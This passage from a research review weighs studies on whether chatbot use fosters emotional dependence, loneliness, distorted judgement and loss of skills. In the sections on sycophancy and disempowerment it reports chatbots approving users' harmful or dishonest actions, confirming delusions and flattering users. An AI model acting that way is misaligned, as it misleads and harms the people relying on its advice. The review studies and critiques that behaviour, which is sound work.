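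A large majority in every group would still choose a human. In the same trial, the topic had no significant effect on loneliness or on contact with real people, so the change in stated preference had not visibly altered people's social lives within the month. The other paper, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), uses the figures to argue that regulation should cover general assistants as well as companion apps. The open-ended group's results give that argument some support, because their preferences shifted towards AI even though they were not told to discuss their feelings.

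Shi and colleagues also collected new evidence in two separate experiments. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would prefer to discuss it with a chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

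Among people who talked to a stranger, the share who preferred AI fell from about 62% before the conversation to 45.5% afterwards. Among those who talked to AI, it hardly changed from about 68%. The researchers conclude that contact with AI makes people more likely to choose it again. Although the questions before and after were not quite the same, most of the gap between the groups seems to come from people who found a stranger more appealing than they had expected. These people also rated the stranger as much less judgemental than they had predicted (d = 1.02).

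If this is right, people prefer AI partly because of a mistaken fear of other people. Someone who confides only in a chatbot would have little chance to discover the mistake, so the preference could persist even if the chatbot did nothing to strengthen it.

### Loneliness over a year of use

Four weeks may be too short for a friendship to lapse. In a panel study, researchers question the same people repeatedly over a longer period to examine whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness, or loneliness predicts later chatbot use. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months.

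The result depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

Both results could be accurate, because the measures capture different things. A man might see his friends as often as before and still feel more alone. The broader measure was also more stable, so a year may be too short for chatbot use to change it. But the analyses were exploratory, and researchers who try several measures are more likely to find an association by chance. Folk and Dunn advise against strong conclusions.

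PsyPost reports that researchers suspect easy but shallow exchanges with AI replace more rewarding ones with people. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this displacement among Character.AI users. They surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. They examined how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed to them.

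People who used Character.AI intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship a year later and to share more about themselves. Among the 331 who were still using it, the number who mentioned companionship when describing their relationship with it rose from 173 to 217. This fits the idea that attachment deepens with use, although people who dropped out of the study may have changed differently.

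Early use did not directly predict later well-being. The researchers did find a small indirect link. Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17 for intensity of use), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives the size of the indirect link:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person whose use was one standard deviation above average would therefore have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a fifth of a point.

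The order of events is also uncertain. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time. Someone who moves to a new city might lose touch with friends, feel worse and turn to Character.AI for company, and the survey results would look the same as displacement. Zhang and colleagues accounted for earlier well-being and earlier chatbot use, but this does not rule out the effects of events during the year.

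### Chatbots against word games, strangers and a waiting list

To test whether chatbot use itself makes people lonelier, Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to the companion app Replika or, as a control, playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships.

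With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would often miss a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect within three weeks, in either direction, but not against a modest one.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people with a stronger desire for company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported greater effects on their relationships. The measure did not distinguish good effects from bad ones, so a woman who thought Replika had greatly improved her friendships would get the same score as one who thought it had ruined them. The finding may help identify the people a companion affects most, but it does not show that the companion harms them.

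Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The researchers had predicted only that Replika would not be more habit-forming than the games. Most volunteers who are paid to use a companion for three weeks evidently do not become dependent on it. People who seek one out when they are lonely or bereaved may respond differently.

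Chatbots can also do some good. Shi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people rated short empathic messages from AI above those from humans (d = 0.55). But in their own experiments, people rated conversations with AI clearly above those with a stranger only if they had asked for AI. Another language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not people had asked for it. Much of the advantage therefore seems to depend on what people expect, which would limit the value of offering a chatbot to someone who wants to talk to a person.

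Talking with a supportive chatbot does not necessarily reduce loneliness over time. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) compared three daily activities over two weeks in a trial with 296 first-semester university students. Some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted a chatbot that Li's team had designed to be consistently supportive, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than journaling.

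This is a demanding test for a chatbot, because new students are often lonely and have much to gain from meeting one another, and a fellow student can become a friend on campus. The trial suggests that a chatbot is a poor substitute for another person when one is available. It is less informative about people who are housebound or have nobody to call at night. The comparison with the journal is more relevant to them, and the chatbot showed no advantage over the journal.

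The best evidence of benefit comes from a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed to provide therapy, published in 2025 by Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues. The participants had symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders, and those who used Therabot improved more than those on a waiting list.

A waiting list is a lenient comparison because people on it receive no attention, know they are not yet in treatment and may put off looking for help elsewhere. Some of Therabot's advantage could therefore come from attention and hope, which a friendly phone call might also provide. Even so, the trial is evidence of a benefit to weigh against the null results from general-purpose chatbots. Its participants had symptoms that could improve, whereas many of the British volunteers were well to begin with. Kirk and colleagues say that they did not test AI trained for therapy.

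### Why the studies give different answers

The studies differ in the product, the amount of use, the comparison group and the measure, and each of these can change the result.

| Study | Product | Amount of use | Compared with | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Llama, made warmer or colder | 5–10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | Colder versions of the same chatbot | Attachment; emotional and social health |
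| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT | At least 5 minutes a day for four weeks | Other voices and topics | Loneliness, social contact, dependence, problematic use |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | At least 10 minutes a day for three weeks | Word games | Loneliness and social health |
| Li | A supportive chatbot | Daily for two weeks | A fellow student; a journal | Loneliness |
| Folk and Dunn | Chatbots used socially | Users' own choice over 12 months | The same people at other times | Emotional isolation; social connection |
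| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI | Users' own choice over about 12 months | Other users | Well-being and time with people |

Studies of chatbots' benefits seem to conflict largely because they use different comparison groups. The same chatbot could help people more than being on a waiting list, no more than keeping a journal, and less than talking to a person, and these results would be consistent. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot needs the comparison that matches what they would otherwise do, which might be talking to a friend, seeing a therapist or spending the evening alone.

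Findings of harm depend just as much on what is measured. The clearest effects in the experiments were on what people felt or said about AI: sadness at parting from it, interest in its future companionship and willingness to confide in it. Loneliness and mental health changed much less, or not at all. The trials were too short to show whether attachment begins to affect people's social lives after months or years, as the displacement theory implies, or remains harmless for most people, like fondness for a radio presenter.

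Differences between products make it hard to generalise. Replika and Character.AI are companion apps, while the British volunteers used a research chatbot to discuss topics the researchers had set. Companies also change their products often, so a trial of one version of ChatGPT may not reliably predict how attached people will become to the next.

The largest gap is in the amount of use. In the three trials that set a daily time, the required conversations add up to roughly two to three and a half hours per person. Augustin and colleagues, discussing delusions, mention a 47-year-old man who had spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot, over 80 times as long. An ethics committee would probably not let researchers assign that much use, so almost all evidence on the heaviest users comes from people who chose it.

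## Does chatbot advice change how people judge, trust and decide?

Effects on judgement are easier to test than those of heavy use, because a single conversation may change how someone sees a quarrel or a choice. The results depend heavily on the kind of decision and on what the researchers compare the chatbot with. In personal conflicts, people felt more in the right after talking to a chatbot that took their side than to one that criticised them. In tasks about money, risk and fairness, ordinary chatbot advice moved people slightly away from their first inclination.

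### One conversation about a conflict

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. The team used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a dispute. They kept only posts whose writers the readers had judged to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was 0% by design. The models approved of the writer's actions in 51% of these posts, and of the actions described in 47% of the statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal behavior.

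On the requests for advice, models approved "48% more" often than people, who approved 39% of the time. This probably means 48 percentage points more, or about 87% of the time, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. The headline figure of 49% for all the material is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47.

These rates exclude replies that neither explicitly approved nor explicitly disapproved. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful actions took a clear position. A 47% approval rate among those equals about one in ten of all replies, which is still a lot of encouragement for actions such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

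Three experiments then tested the effect on people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a randomly assigned reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a randomly assigned chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

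| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, after approval compared with disapproval | Willingness to repair, after approval compared with disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Participant's own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

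The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because participants already had settled views of the people involved. Even so, participants' sense of being right averaged about 5.2 after chatting with the approving model and 4.2 after chatting with the disapproving one. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after chatting with the disapproving model, compared with 50% after the approving one. The experiments measured intentions and draft messages, so they do not show how many people would have reconciled.

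A warm tone did not change these judgements. Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and agreement separately, which Kirk and colleagues did not do in the British trials, and found that only agreement affected how right people felt.

Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Labelling replies as AI-written would therefore probably not protect users. The replies affected participants more if they thought the adviser was objective, and many described the approving chatbots as "fair" or "honest". The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

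### The choice of comparison

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to the journal that published the experiments, Meng (2026) accepted that they establish a causal link but questioned the human baseline. Meng's main objection, extracted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), was that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people treat one another in real life, where they also flatter. Meng added that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

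In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the dispute because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. Paid online raters gave similar results. They did not settle whether a friend's advice would be closer to a chatbot's. A friend who always takes one's side may be as sycophantic as a chatbot, though a friend also has to live with the consequences.

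Meng's objection is to the claim that chatbots approve more than people do, so it matters less for the experiments, which compared approving replies with disapproving ones. But without a neutral reply, the experiments cannot show whether approval made people surer of themselves or disapproval made them less sure. For example, if participants in the live chats would have rated themselves 4.7 without any advice, the two chatbots might each have moved that rating by half a point, in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

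*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Cheng and Lee also worked on, did include a neutral chatbot. To produce its replies, a model wrote a draft and then removed any affirming language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one.

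This null result suggests that criticism produced part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. It is not conclusive, because people can feel more justified without blaming the other person more. If criticism accounts for much of the difference, agreeable chatbots may distort judgement only slightly, but their users miss a chance to reconsider.

### Decisions about money, risk and fairness

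To learn whether advice makes decisions better or worse, researchers also need to know what people would have decided without it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave each of 1,510 US adults ten tasks from a set of 30, such as sharing $3 with a stranger, investing money or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide immediately, to talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or to talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

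People who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together after using the ordinary chatbot, even though it was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. If people had taken these considerations at face value, the two sides should have moved further apart, as 82.3% of the 249 researchers who predicted the result expected.

| Condition | Considerations that supported the person's leaning | Gap between the final choices of the two sides |
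|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 standard deviations |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | about 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | about 1.00 |

Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed almost all of the convergence, but it did not push the two sides further apart than they were without advice.

The ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Convergence is not necessarily an improvement on other tasks, such as deciding how much to give a stranger, because a generous person who gives less after a chat has not corrected a mistake.

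Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the rest of the reply. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than less frequent users did. This resembles the result of simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which users who knew about sycophancy were much less likely to spiral into a false belief. The content of the advice matters too. More than a third of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised went against the person's leaning, whereas the confirming examples in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle never showed people that a guess was wrong.

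Personal conflicts may be different from tasks like working out a tax bill, because the chatbot hears only one side and has few facts to add. It cannot find out, for example, what a user's sister meant by a remark. Conlon and Schwardmann found similar convergence in moral and non-moral tasks, but sharing $3 with a stranger involves much less pride than a family quarrel.

The evidence on political opinions is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models did not change attitudes to four polarised issues, though versions instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of a chatbot. The versions ranged from one that put accuracy first to an extremely sycophantic one, and people changed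 their opinions about equally often with each. However, with about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

### Why people prefer agreement

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The researchers conclude that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because it attracts users even though it distorts their judgement.

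Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants hold short conversations about a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. When asked which one they wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

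People don't always prefer a more sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain found that people rated an ordinary model about as highly as the sycophantic versions, but found a version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying. When a simulated user pressed the models to change their answers, the accuracy-first version kept to the truth on 81.9% of test questions, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model.

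These results are consistent with each other if ordinary chatbots are already about as agreeable as most people want. A company would then gain little by adding flattery but might lose approval by removing it. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of 102 other models fits this idea. All the models raised more considerations for the option the user was leaning toward than against it, but sycophancy had not increased significantly since 2024.

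Companies can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic says that after it changed the training data, Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance.

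### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what people ask for on their own, outside experiments, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, one language model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest for three kinds of disempowerment potential on a scale from none to severe.

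At the severe level, the paper gives an exact rate only for reality distortion, 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The other two rates in the table come from an online summary, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, and lie within the range the paper reports.

| Kind of potential | What could happen to the user | What counts as severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Forms false beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
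| Value judgement distortion | Makes moral judgements that do not reflect their own values | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | Acts against their own values | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These averages combine topics with very different rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The risk is concentrated in the kind of personal advice that Cheng and colleagues studied.

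In most of the conversations with potential for disempowerment, users actively asked the chatbot who was right, whether a partner was manipulative or what message to send, and they rarely objected to the answer. Reality distortion came mainly from the chatbot agreeing with what users already believed, and rarely from it making things up.

To study changes over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise began around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, though it continued gradually for months. A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the increase, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. But people may have become more willing to confide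 in Claude, or a different group may have started to rate conversations.

For all three kinds, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average rated conversation. Approval was above average when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values. People who have accepted a falsehood usually don't know that something went wrong, unlike people who regret sending a message. A company that relied on users' ratings might therefore learn about bad decisions but miss false beliefs.

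### The gap between potential and actual harm

A conversation rated high for potential could mislead a user, but it may not have done so. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about an illness. The doctor could harm the patient, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor uses this power.

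The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment. In 0.048% of conversations, a user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, for example by acting on it. In 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of actual disempowerment involving value judgements.

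Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. The figures could also be too high. A man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him may have believed it for years. If the chatbot agrees and he then confronts them, the transcript looks the same whether or not the conversation changed his mind.

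Researchers cannot tell from a single transcript whether a person changed, because it contains no independent record of what they believed before and usually nothing about what they did afterwards. They also cannot tell how many people are at risk. Suppose each user has 260 conversations a year, and an average of 1 in 1,300 conversations involves severe reality distortion potential. If these cases were spread randomly across users, about 18% of users would have at least one in a year. If they all involved the same 1% of users, each of those people would have about 20 a year. Researchers would have to link each person's conversations over time to distinguish these possibilities, which Sharma and colleagues did not do for privacy reasons.

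### Trust over repeated sessions

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) analysed data from 992 participants who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. About a third used a chatbot that had no information about them. The others used one that had either summaries of their earlier conversations or a profile based on a survey they had completed beforehand.

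| Participants' rating | Average rise per session | Effect size per session (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.15 points | 0.19 |
| Its competence | 0.14 points | 0.15 |
| Its usefulness | 0.14 points | 0.12 |
| Depth of what they disclosed | 0.11 points | 0.12 |
| Willingness to take its advice | 0.08 points | 0.08 |

Closeness therefore rose by about 0.6 points between the first day and the last. The effect sizes are larger than an ordinary Cohen's d would be because the researchers divided by the variation left after accounting for stable differences between people.

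Personal information made little difference to most of these trends, much as memory had little effect in the British trial. But participants revealed more facts, feelings and opinions as the days passed, and these disclosures increased faster when the chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations. Participants did not report that these conversations were deeper, so people may not notice how much more they tell a chatbot that remembers them.

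Every participant used a chatbot, so part of the rise could have come from growing used to the study. The topic also changed each day, and the analysis excluded dropouts, who may have liked the chatbot less. The exact size of the trends is therefore uncertain.

Growing trust is a problem only if people trust the chatbot more than its reliability warrants. After the last session, the researchers tested whether people would accept the chatbot's impossible suggestions for using a household object. Personalisation had no significant effect on how many they accepted. But the researchers ran this test only once, so they could not tell whether five days of use had made people less critical.

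Trust may also stop growing after the first few days. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either had 12 sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or used no chatbot. Of the session ratings, only feeling understood by the chatbot rose over time, while its perceived helpfulness and people's intention to act on its advice did not. Participants in the month-long British trial found warm chatbots less engaging as the weeks passed.

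People act on chatbot advice. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. They also describe experiments by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons, so users seem to judge at least some advice on its merits.

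### Whether the effects last, add up or fade

Cheng and colleagues measured people's views of their conflicts straight after the conversation. Participants who felt fully justified then might later have apologised or become more stubborn. The published results do not include a follow-up after a few weeks to check whether the relationships had recovered.

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the best available test of whether such effects accumulate. It used topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on participants' intellectual humility (d = 0.01) or on how favourably they compared themselves with the average person (d = 0.06). It also did not make participants significantly more certain of their views, and their certainty did not increase over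 the sessions.

People with the sycophantic chatbot came closer to preferring AI over friends and family for personal advice (d = 0.19), although they still slightly favoured people. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent as much time with others as before. The shift towards AI advice appeared early and persisted without clearly growing, though twelve conversations over three weeks may be too few to reveal a slow change.

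The chatbots in this trial kept no record of earlier sessions, whereas many commercial ones do. Stored profiles often increase agreement. Jain and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, agreed 15% more often even when the added text had nothing to do with the user. A chatbot might therefore agree with a person more and more over a year of use, and trials with a fixed level of sycophancy would not capture that increase.

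Chatbots can also change beliefs for the better. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), an experiment cited by Cheng and colleagues, found lasting reductions in people's belief in conspiracy theories. The chatbot in that experiment argued against beliefs with evidence, and one that merely agrees with people may have a less lasting effect.

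Even a brief change in judgement can have permanent results if someone acts on it. A user who ends a relationship after one conversation with a chatbot may feel differently a week later, when the other person no longer wants to talk. Sharma and colleagues suggest that harm can build up as each decision leads to circumstances the person would not otherwise have chosen. They examined each conversation separately, so they have no data on whether this happens.

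## Does relying on a chatbot weaken effort and skill?

People use chatbots for tasks such as solving maths problems, writing essays and finding bugs in programs. They usually do these tasks better with the chatbot's help. How well they later do without it depends largely on how they used it, and there is little evidence on whether years of use weaken skills they already have.

The word "deskilling" can refer to four things. A student who lets ChatGPT do her algebra homework may never learn algebra. An accountant who once learned it may forget it through lack of practice. A third person may still know how to solve an equation but give up quickly because working unaided now feels too slow. A fourth may sensibly decide to let a tool do the algebra, as most people do with long division. Only the accountant has lost a skill, though all four might do badly on a surprise test.

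### Fractions with and without a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 US adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with sums such as 3/5 + 1/4. The researchers randomly chose 191 of them to have a GPT-5 chatbot for the first 12 problems. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a user could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

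The other two experiments had the same basic design. The table shows how people did on the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: chatbot group | Solved: control group | Skipped: chatbot group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

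The large gap in the first experiment is unreliable because of a selection problem. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do basic fractions. This worked in the control group, but such people in the chatbot group could pass by copying answers. Including people who failed an attention check, the team excluded 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 chatbot users.

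An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a quarter of each group cannot do fractions and would solve 10% of the final problems, while everyone else would solve 74%. If the control group lost its weakest quarter and the chatbot group kept theirs, the control group would average 74% and the chatbot group 58%, even with no effect from the chatbot.

In the second experiment, everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who got all of them wrong. This time they excluded similar shares of both groups, about 12% and 13%. They also gave the controls a panel of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost some form of help. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points (d = 0.20) but was still statistically significant, while the rise in skipped problems was not. This is the best estimate of the three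 because it comes from the largest sample and avoids the selection problem.

Liu and colleagues counted a skipped problem as unsolved. In each experiment, about half of the gap came from extra skips and half from extra wrong answers. The results therefore mix willingness to try with ability. Looking at skips alone doesn't separate the two, since a person may skip a problem because she cannot solve it or because she sees no reason to struggle when the pay is the same.

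### Why people who wanted answers did worse

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants who had the chatbot how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved fewer of the final problems than those who asked for hints or clarification (65% compared with 76%) and skipped more (13% compared with 5%).

These differences are only correlational, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot but let people choose how to use it. Someone who was bored from the start might both ask for answers and skip problems later. The groups scored similarly on the three easy opening problems, but those problems were a weak test of patience.

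People who had access to the chatbot but said they did not use it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group. Both groups had practised without AI, so the gap probably reflects differences between the people in them. If the most able or determined people avoid the chatbot, those who use it will look worse even if it does them no harm.

### Learning that never happened

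Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested whether hints are better than answers by assigning them at random in a trial with nearly a thousand pupils. The trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

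Some pupils practised with a version of GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Their practice grades were 48% higher than those of pupils without AI, but their grades on a later unaided exam were 17% lower. Other pupils used a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions. Their practice grades were 127% higher, and their exam grades showed little of this drop. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the difference in exam results is good evidence that the way a chatbot helps can affect learning. But even the tutor version did not clearly improve exam grades compared with practising without AI.

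Adults can miss out on learning in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to complete tasks with Trio, a code library they had never used. Anthropic, which presents the trial as its own research, reports that the 52 mostly junior engineers had up to 35 minutes and that a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz shortly afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (d = 0.74). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

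The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than those who let it do the work. But the researchers sorted people into six patterns of use, and the highest-scoring pattern, which averaged 86%, included only two people. As in the fraction experiments, participants chose how to use the AI themselves.

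*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite overall result. It gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI then scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test. Some of this gain may have come from cheating, since more students in the AI group broke the rules during the test. On a test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the lead was 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068).

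One likely reason for the difference is that the AI replaced different parts of the work. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain gene editing still has to understand the explanation, but a person who copies the answer to a fraction problem skips the only skill it practises. Contractor and Reyes also set a fixed study time, and students with AI used nearly all of it, spending less time writing and more time reading and searching.

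Students who had AI write for them produced essays that scored 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than the control group's. There were probably fewer than ten of these students, and they had chosen to use AI this way. Contractor and Reyes reviewed six experiments that provide stronger evidence. Researchers randomly steered some learners away from having AI do the work, which improved later test scores in four of the six experiments, including the Turkish trial.

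Results from university courses vary similarly. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students on a mathematical proof course who were randomly given early access to AI support scored slightly higher on homework but no better on the unaided midterm. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised written exams, when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. Across 14 other experiments, Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of these tested specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence of what happens when students ask an ordinary chatbot for answers.

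### Whether existing skills decay

None of these studies shows that people lost an established skill. The pupils, programmers and undergraduates were learning something new, and most people in the fraction experiments could still do fractions after 15 minutes with a chatbot. To detect such a loss, researchers need to study people who were already good at a task before they started using a tool for part of it.

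The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI was a program that marks possible growths on the screen, not a chatbot. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the program, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4% for the examinations they did without AI.

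A drop of 6 percentage points matters to patients, but the doctors may not have become less skilled. The researchers did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so the patients examined without the program once it was in routine use may have been less likely to have adenomas. The review lists changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation among the possible explanations.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such drop. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of a similar program. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used the program and in 27.2% after they stopped. This result is uncertain enough to allow for a modest decline, but probably not one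 as large as the Polish estimate. The less experienced doctors found more growths with the program, but it is unclear whether this gain lasted after they stopped using it.

The studies included few doctors and their results conflict, so it is unclear whether even this one skill decays. A chatbot might also affect skills differently because it can complete a whole task, while the colonoscopy program only marks places for the doctor to check.

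### Lower effort, or a sensible choice

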